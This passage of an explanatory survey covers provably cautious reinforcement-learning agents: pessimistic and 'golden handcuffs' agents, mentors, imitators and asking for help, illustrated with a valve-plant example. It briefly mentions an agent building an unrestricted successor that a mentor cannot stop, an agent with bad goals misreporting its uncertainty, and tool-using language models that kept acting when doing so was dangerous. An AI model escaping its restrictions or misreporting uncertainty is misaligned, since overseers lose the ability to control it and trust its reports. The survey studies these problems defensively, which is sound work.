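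If the demonstrator's true policy is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The new policy therefore diverges from the demonstrator no more than it diverges from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the set is large enough, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. They summarise the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". The new policy must also be allowed to ask for help, since it may have no safe action to take.

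### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 design uses neither the worst-case calculation nor the mentor-models. Their agent maximises expected reward over all its world-models, as an ordinary Bayesian would. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments in which rewards can fall to −L. The agent is like an employee in golden handcuffs, who is paid so well that they won't risk leaving. Once it regularly receives high rewards, a new plan can gain it little and might lose it a great deal.

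Suppose L is 100 and a disaster means a reward of −100 forever. Valve A is the familiar plan, and valve B is the novel one.

| Plan | Value if all goes well | Probability of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open valve A | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| Open valve B | 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| Best plan after an unexplained explosion | 1 | 2% | −1.02 |

The agent opens valve A. It would open valve B only if it assigned disaster a probability below about 0.5%. If valve A gave 0.99 instead of 0.5, that threshold would fall to about 0.02%, because the agent would have less to gain from opening valve B.

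The agent has one or more mentors, and one of them takes over whenever the agent's best expected value is −1 or lower, as in the last row. Since real rewards are never negative, such a low value can come only from models that predict a disaster. To learn from what mentors do, the agent also hands over control at random times, less often as time goes on.

The agent's fear of familiar actions fades because models that predict negative rewards lose weight each time those rewards fail to arrive. With a discount factor of γ and a prior weight of w for the true environment, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the agent yields for safety is at most

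L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

If L is 100, γ is 0.99 and w is 1/1,000, this is about 69,000 steps, or 189 years at one decision a day.

They also prove how quickly the agent catches up with its mentors. Over T steps, the sum of its squared shortfalls from the best mentor grows no faster than T^(2/3) × ln T. For any fixed ε above zero, the number of steps on which it falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so the share of such steps tends to zero when ε is below 1/3. Cohen and Hutter had no such rate. But the constants in the bound are large. When L = 100, one of its terms, 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3), is larger than T until T reaches about 230 trillion. Until then the bound gives no information, because no squared shortfall can be more than 1. As before, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation and does not count any damage already done.

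### Measuring novelty

In their safety proof, Ebtekar and Cohen measure how novel a moment is by its stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history one symbol at a time and halts at exactly that moment. In *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (2017), Andreev, Posobin and Shen explain the idea with directions for a driver. Specifying the Nth exit on a long road takes about log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for the millionth exit. "The first exit after the first bridge" is equally short however far away the bridge is. But "the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver can't recognise that exit on reaching it.

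At the plant, "stop when someone first opens valve B" is a short program, whether the valve is opened on day 10 or day 10 million. That moment therefore has low stopping complexity, which means high novelty. An ordinary day late in a long record usually has high stopping complexity, because a program that stops there has to specify the date.

Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the concept in *Universal probability-free prediction*, which treats a law of nature as the set of observations it forbids. A program can therefore halt as soon as it detects a violation. A moment is novel in this sense if it breaks a short law that had held until then, such as "nobody opens valve B".

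A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the probability that a program written by coin tosses would halt at exactly a given moment in a history. Each n-bit program that halts at that moment contributes 2⁻ⁿ. A program halts at most once on a given history, so the stopping probabilities of all moments in that history add up to at most 1. For example, at most 1,000 moments can have a stopping probability of 1 in 1,000 or more.

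The proof is close to Cohen and Hutter's argument about twins. For every program that would halt now, the agent's prior contains environments that fit the history so far but give −L forever once the program halts. Their total weight is at least the stopping probability times a constant. If that weight is 2/(L + 1) or more, the expected value of every plan is at most −1, so a mentor takes over. For the same reason, an agent in control won't take an action that would create such a moment.

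It follows that if a program of K bits can recognise an event, and

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

then the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. C is a constant that depends on neither the event nor the environment. If something else causes the event first, a mentor takes over at once and can shut the agent down. A larger L also gives protection after the first occurrence. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, the event must happen at least 36 times before the agent can cause it.

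| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent plans | Worst case over the likeliest models | Average over all models, some with rewards of −L |
| Protection from a sufficiently simple event | With probability at least 1 − δ | Certain |
| If the true environment is complex | Safety needs a β closer to 1 | Safety needs no larger L, but learning may be slower |
| Performance | Eventually matches the mentor | Matches the best mentor, with a known rate |

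Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem requires the true environment to be among the agent's models. Ebtekar and Cohen assume this only for their performance results. Their safety proof depends on what the agent's prior contains, not on which environment is real.

### The price of the guarantee

Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L that Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee requires. A catastrophe that is easy to describe in English may still need a very long program, because the program has to detect it from the agent's actions, observations and rewards. For example, "the pipes have burst" is four words, but a program that detects a burst from camera images might take millions of bits.

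We can use their result to estimate what a large L costs, by applying it to the event "someone acts". This happens at every step, so at step n it happens for the nth time, and a very short program can recognise it. Suppose the designers choose L to protect against a catastrophe that takes 40 bits more to describe than "someone acts". The agent can then choose its own action at step n only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > 2⁴⁰

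This first holds when n is about 1.2 billion, so mentors must make every decision until then. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text. For 100 extra bits, mentors would have to make more than 10²⁶ decisions. Records of the mentors' past decisions could count towards the total, but the plant's log contains only 10,000.

The post by michaelcohen raises a similar doubt about the earlier agent. The more pessimistic that agent is, the more observations it needs before it starts to act, and at a β high enough for confidence in its safety, it might never become much better than a human. Commenting on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees that it is unclear whether any such method can be safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and still useful enough to replace other techniques. Shah still considers it an underrated point that preventing AI systems from doing drastic things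 in new situations would be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe.

Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful that the agent would be useful. They expect even a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit patterns it is more than 99% sure are real, and they think people often miss such patterns. This could give the agent an advantage over an imitator, but they offer no proof beyond simple cases like the coin.

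Neither agent is practical. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating their agent is feasible only with very simple sets of models. No program can compute Ebtekar and Cohen's agent exactly, because no program can always determine whether the agent's expected value has fallen to −1. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, since some research attributes the success of such networks to how closely they resemble ideal Bayesian prediction. michaelcohen suggests training an adversary to find a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts a bad outcome from the agent's plan. But the proofs rely on the agent giving enough weight to models in which a new event brings disaster. An approximation that predicts well could leave those models out, because they fit the past no better than models in which the same event is harmless.

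The guarantees also depend on the mentor's behaviour. Both designs can ensure that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, but only if a program can recognise such actions within the required limits. For a human mentor, such a program might be extremely long. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that a mentor takes over a situation that other policies have shaped. A mentor who would never burst the pipes at a well-kept plant might do so after the agent has neglected it.

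Like a quantilizer, the agent might also build a successor without its restrictions. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor who then took control of the agent might be unable to stop the successor.

Finally, both agents avoid good unprecedented events, such as the first cure for a disease, as readily as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal methods can establish that these mentors are safe. A mentor who opens valve B would give the agent the evidence it lacks, but the mentor has to know whether opening the valve is safe.

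## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A single trial would show whether valve B is good. Whether the trial is worthwhile depends largely on whether the owners can undo a bad result. Suppose L is 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and the owners can return to valve A after one bad day. Opening valve B once is then worth 100 in the good environment, because they keep using it, and −10 + 49.5 = 39.5 in the bad one. Never opening it is worth 50. The trial is therefore better than never opening valve B if the probability that valve B is good is above about 17%.

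If opening a bad valve B makes the plant lose 10 a day forever, the trial is worth −1,000 in the bad environment. The threshold then rises to 95.5%, the same as for owners who were choosing for only one morning, because the owners learn the result too late to use it.

### Why thorough explorers come to harm

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming either that the learner can get from any situation to any other, or that it starts afresh after each attempt. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show why a learner needs some assumption of this kind. In the first, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, where every later reward is 0. In the second, the two actions swap roles. A learner that does not know which environment it is in cannot be sure of avoiding the trap, and once in the trap it cannot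 get out, whatever it learns.

A designer might settle for a weaker goal called asymptotic optimality. In every environment that a program can simulate, the learner must eventually do about as well as possible from wherever it then is. A learner stuck in a trap meets this standard, since nothing it could do there would be better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this goal is dangerous. They assume that no course of action earns almost the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either cause any given event or permanently lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. At the plant, such an agent will eventually open valve B unless it permanently loses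 the ability to do so, for example because someone welds the valve shut.

The proof uses another pair of environments.

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the agent has tried the sequence n + 1 times, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so its history is the same in both environments. In the second, it passes up the maximum reward again and again, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
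4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try the sequence infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids new events because it imagines an environment in which they lead to zero reward, whereas the agent here tries everything because it imagines one in which they lead to very high reward.

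The theorem does not establish how soon the harm will come. It also does not apply to an agent that maximises expected reward, because such an agent may decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is about 1 in 103, and another attempt isn't worth the lost reward. The agent might therefore miss rewards that begin at step 200.

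### Letting someone else explore

A mentor can supply the information that a trial would give, often at lower risk. A mentor who knows something about valve B will act differently in the good and bad environments, so the mentor's choices are evidence about the valve.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can only learn a finite amount, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation.

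In tests, Mentee moved around a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Some cells contained dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than either its mentor or three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

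However, Mentee is safe only while it explores. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, and a wrong generalisation could still lead it into a trap. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and Ebtekar and Cohen's "golden handcuffs" agent reduce this danger by taking possible disasters into account when they plan.

### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy gets a stronger result by assuming more about the mentor, here called an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward available in the long run. In every situation, the advisor must also have a probability above some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

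The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor would behave in it. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best policy for it for a while, then draws again. It removes hypotheses from the list once they become improbable enough. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

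Suppose a bad valve B would destroy the plant, and ε is 0.1. The advisor opens valve B more than one time in ten in the good environment and never in the bad one. When the agent draws the good hypothesis, it wants to open valve B, but the advisor would never do so under the bad hypothesis, so the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor opens valve B, the agent can discard the bad hypothesis and open the valve every day from then on, which earns more than the advisor's policy. If the advisor instead chooses valve A 44 times in a row, which has less than a 1% chance of happening in the good environment, the agent will soon give up on valve B.

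Kosoy proves that regret and delegation both become small relative to the length of the task. If the agent looks 10,000 times as far ahead, the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. But the bounds are very loose, and they contain a constant that Kosoy does not specify. Even if we set it to 1, an agent with 100 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and small losses from recoverable mistakes gets no useful guarantee until it looks about 100 trillion steps ahead.

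### How closely a cautious imitator follows its demonstrator

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* asks its demonstrator for help when the plausible demonstrator policies disagree, and it needs no information about rewards.

An importance ratio shows why this is fairly safe. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the plausible ones, the imitator chooses each action with at most the demonstrator's probability. It also asks for help with probability θ, and the demonstrator might then take the same action. The action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always chose. If the imitator asks 1% of the time over 100 steps, any course of events is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator made every choice.

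This argument requires the imitator to ask rarely and to keep the true policy in its plausible set. It ranks policies by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all those ranked above it. If the true policy starts with a probability of w, the chance that the set ever loses it is at most α/w. With k possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of all the imitator's query probabilities is at most

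k × (24/w + 12)/α³

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, though the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

The main theorem concerns any event that has a small probability p over t steps when the demonstrator makes every choice. When the imitator acts instead, the probability that the event happens while the true policy stays in the set is at most

S / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³

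where S is t² times the limit on queries above, and x is S/(27p). The bound tends to zero as p does, but very slowly. With w = 1/2, α = 0.05, two actions and only ten steps, S is 96 million, and the bound stays above 1 until p is below about 10⁻¹⁹⁹. It establishes that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it gives no useful number for a catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion.

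The imitator did much better in a simulation than this bound suggests. It took over from a travel agent who chose restaurant features for three fussy clients. A client would quit if the recommendations made it more than 100 times as likely that someone was using the wrong preferences. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies. Over 32,768 steps, including roughly 12,300 client requests, it asked the travel agent for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. But the true policy was on the imitator's list, as the theorems require, and nobody can expect to write a list that contains a real person's exact policy.

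### Many small risks

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At each step the agent sees a situation, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T steps, and the agent's regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

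The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a slightly different situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most λ times the distance between the two situations.

They first prove that this assumption is not enough. If an agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows, so in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

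To see how, suppose the situation is a number between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled temperature, λ is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one valve, chosen by a separate coin toss, is perfectly safe. The other valve's risk of catastrophe rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there and will be wrong about half the time. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over about 450,000 such choices, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

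No single choice in this example is very dangerous. An agent that asked only when it saw a serious risk would never ask, and it would still almost certainly fail.

### When asking is enough

That example is difficult because the mentor's policy could switch between valves in any pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for mentors whose policies a learner could pick up if no mistake were catastrophic. For example, the mentor might open valve B whenever the temperature is above some threshold. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that class must have a finite Littlestone or VC dimension. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be reasonably spread out, so that an adversary cannot keep choosing the values that would fool the learner.

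One part of the algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions. It asks for help at random times and gives less weight to policies that disagree with the answers. The other part checks whether a proposed action is familiar. It finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if the distance from the current situation is above a threshold.

Learning to predict the mentor limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each one can add to the risk of catastrophe. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps with a one-dimensional situation produce about 100 mistakes. With a distance threshold of 1 in 10,000, each mistake adds at most λ/10,000 to the risk. The total added risk is about λ/100, or 1% if λ is 1.

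A longer task would normally accumulate more risk, but the agent adjusts its threshold to the task's length, which is known in advance. For a billion steps, it would use a threshold of one in a million, and the total added risk would fall to about 0.1%. It would also ask for help less often, on about 3% of steps instead of about 10%.

These rates deteriorate quickly when situations have more features, because the mentor's answers have to cover a much larger space.

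| Number of features | Added risk over a million steps, if λ is 1 | Share of steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

Without local generalization, a single wrong action could be fatal even in a situation that looked familiar. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent would then have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible in general even for learnable classes of policies.

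### Earning reward as well

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving much. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in environments where some changes are permanent. They imagine the agent and the mentor starting from the same situation and acting separately for T steps. The agent's regret is how much less total reward it earns than the mentor. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, it loses reward at every later step. Mentee's guarantee, by contrast, starts from whatever situation the agent has reached.

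The proof reuses the earlier kind of agent with its algorithm unchanged. That agent never sees payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. We can therefore define catastrophe to include any drift away from the situations the mentor would reach. An agent that avoids this kind of catastrophe ends up in much the same situations as the mentor and takes much the same actions there, so it gets nearly as much reward. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in avoiding catastrophe, which shrinks to zero, so its average loss of reward per step also shrinks to zero.

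Plaut and colleagues describe their rates as "only barely sublinear" when situations have many features. Ignoring constants, the average loss over a million steps is about 3% of the maximum reward with one feature and 53% with ten. They suggest a log of past behaviour could help, because the agent would no longer need the mentor's answers to cover every kind of situation.

The table compares what each guarantee assumes and delivers.

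| Work | What the mentor must be like | What else it assumes | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | Has a policy that the agent considers possible | A program can simulate the environment | Eventually matches the mentor from its current situation |
| Kosoy | Never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | A finite list of hypotheses contains the truth | Approaches the best possible reward |
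| *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* | Has a policy on the imitator's list | A well-chosen α | Keeps very unlikely events unlikely |
| Plaut and colleagues, on catastrophe | Has a policy in a known, learnable class | Local generalization and exact distances | Avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues, on reward | As in the row above | As in the row above, also for what follows each action | Earns nearly as much as the mentor |

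Only Kosoy's agent is guaranteed nearly optimal reward even with a mediocre mentor, but the guarantee requires the world to be finite. Plaut and colleagues' agent is guaranteed only to nearly match its mentor, but this holds even if the agent never sees the same situation twice.

### When nobody is there to ask

Sometimes there is no mentor, but the agent can safely do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has already learned a policy for familiar situations. In each new situation, the agent either follows that policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy's reward is positive in the most familiar situation and changes by at most λ per unit of distance from there.

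They prove two negative results. The first concerns agents that ignore how unfamiliar a situation is. Suppose the chance of a situation more than d units away is 1/d, so that very strange situations are rare but the average distance is infinite. If the reward is 1 − λ × distance, an agent that always acts on its first step has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms have this problem because they begin by trying every action once.

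The other result shows that caution cannot always succeed. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, each 1,000 units from anything familiar. Its policy might earn 1 in every situation or −999 in every situation. An agent that never acts misses a total reward of 1,000 in the good environment, and an agent that acts even once loses 999 in the bad one. The agent has no safer situation in which to find out which environment it is in.

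Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm marks out a trusted region around the familiar situation. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, or about 14 units for a million steps. The agent always abstains outside this region. It divides the inside into small cells and acts in each one until the results there show that acting does harm. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret falls to zero.

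The agent still learns by making mistakes, but only ones it can recover from. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is permanent, because any finite loss becomes negligible over a long enough time. That reasoning would not apply if opening valve B destroyed the plant. The method also needs a safe way to do nothing. The plant's owners can leave both valves shut for a day, but a driverless car cannot safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

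### Whether the mentor knows better

The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't ensure safety if the mentor is unsafe. If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each day, an agent with zero regret also has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 days. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system for that purpose.

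A mentor's overall record can also be misleading, because a cautious agent asks for help mainly in situations that are unusual for it, and these may well be new to the mentor too. Suppose a mentor makes a serious mistake on one morning in 10,000, but only on unusual mornings, which make up 1% of the total. If the agent asks only on those mornings, the mentor will make a serious mistake one time in 100.

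In Kosoy's design, a mentor who avoids valve B out of habit would mislead the agent without endangering it. The agent would treat the mentor's 44 choices of valve A as strong evidence against valve B, even if valve B were good. But if the mentor opened valve B out of curiosity, the result could be fatal.

It also matters whether the mentor acts or only approves the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, not because people recognise the danger. For example, a plant operator might never think of opening six valves in a particular dangerous order. The operator would then not do it when choosing the actions, but might approve it if the agent proposed it.

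### Getting an answer in time

In the theorems, the agent can wait for an answer before it acts. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, notes that people may respond too slowly to check every action, and that constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of AI systems grows. If 1,000 agents each make ten decisions a minute and ask for help with 1% of them, their supervisors receive 100 questions a minute.

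Plaut proposes that agents ask only when they are uncertain, and do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. This works well when waiting does little harm. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres while a driver takes five seconds to understand the problem, so it needs a fallback that is safe for at least five seconds.

### Noticing that a situation is new

An agent also has to recognise when it needs help. The algorithms by Plaut and colleagues use the exact distance between the current situation and earlier ones. They work without information about which features matter, provided that the correct distances come from another source. In practice, getting those distances requires a nearly perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

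Plaut describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. It had learned to go right, which earned the same rewards in training as going to the coin, so this is the two-environment problem with two possible goals in place of two possible environments.

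In follow-up work, Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask for help, and a mentor then finished the level. They tested several ways of deciding when to ask against a simple baseline that asked at random at the start of a level. Two sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than this baseline. One used an ensemble of models, and the other learned a boundary around the training data. Plaut suspects that such methods struggle because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than the ones researchers usually test them on.

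Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer it went without finishing, the more likely it was to ask at some point. At 1% per step, for example, an agent that finished in 50 steps would have a 39% chance of asking, while one still going after 500 would have a 99% chance.

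Asking for help at random times works in CoinRun because running past the coin does no harm. It would be of little use at the plant if opening valve B caused an immediate explosion, since the agent would probably ask too late. The best methods had only moderate success, and Plaut recommends testing them in games where pursuing the wrong goal is harmful.

An agent might also notice that a situation is new and choose not to ask. Plaut accepts that an agent with bad goals would probably misreport its uncertainty and presents asking for help as part of training an agent to have good goals, not as a way to catch one that already has bad ones. The agent should be uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask.

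### Instructions to be careful

Telling a language model to be careful is much easier than building any of these algorithms. In another of Plaut's projects, language models that used software tools tended to keep acting even when doing so was dangerous. The researchers added to the models' instructions that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the models' average safety score by 0.4 and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03.

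This is a good result for a few lines of text, but a written instruction does not provide the kind of guarantee that Kosoy or Plaut and colleagues prove. Kosoy's agent delegates because its program compares every remaining hypothesis before each action, so we can work out in advance when it will ask. A language model has only learned from training examples to follow instructions. The same limitation applies to any code of conduct that a developer trains a model to follow, even one that requires the model to give up on a task rather than break a rule.
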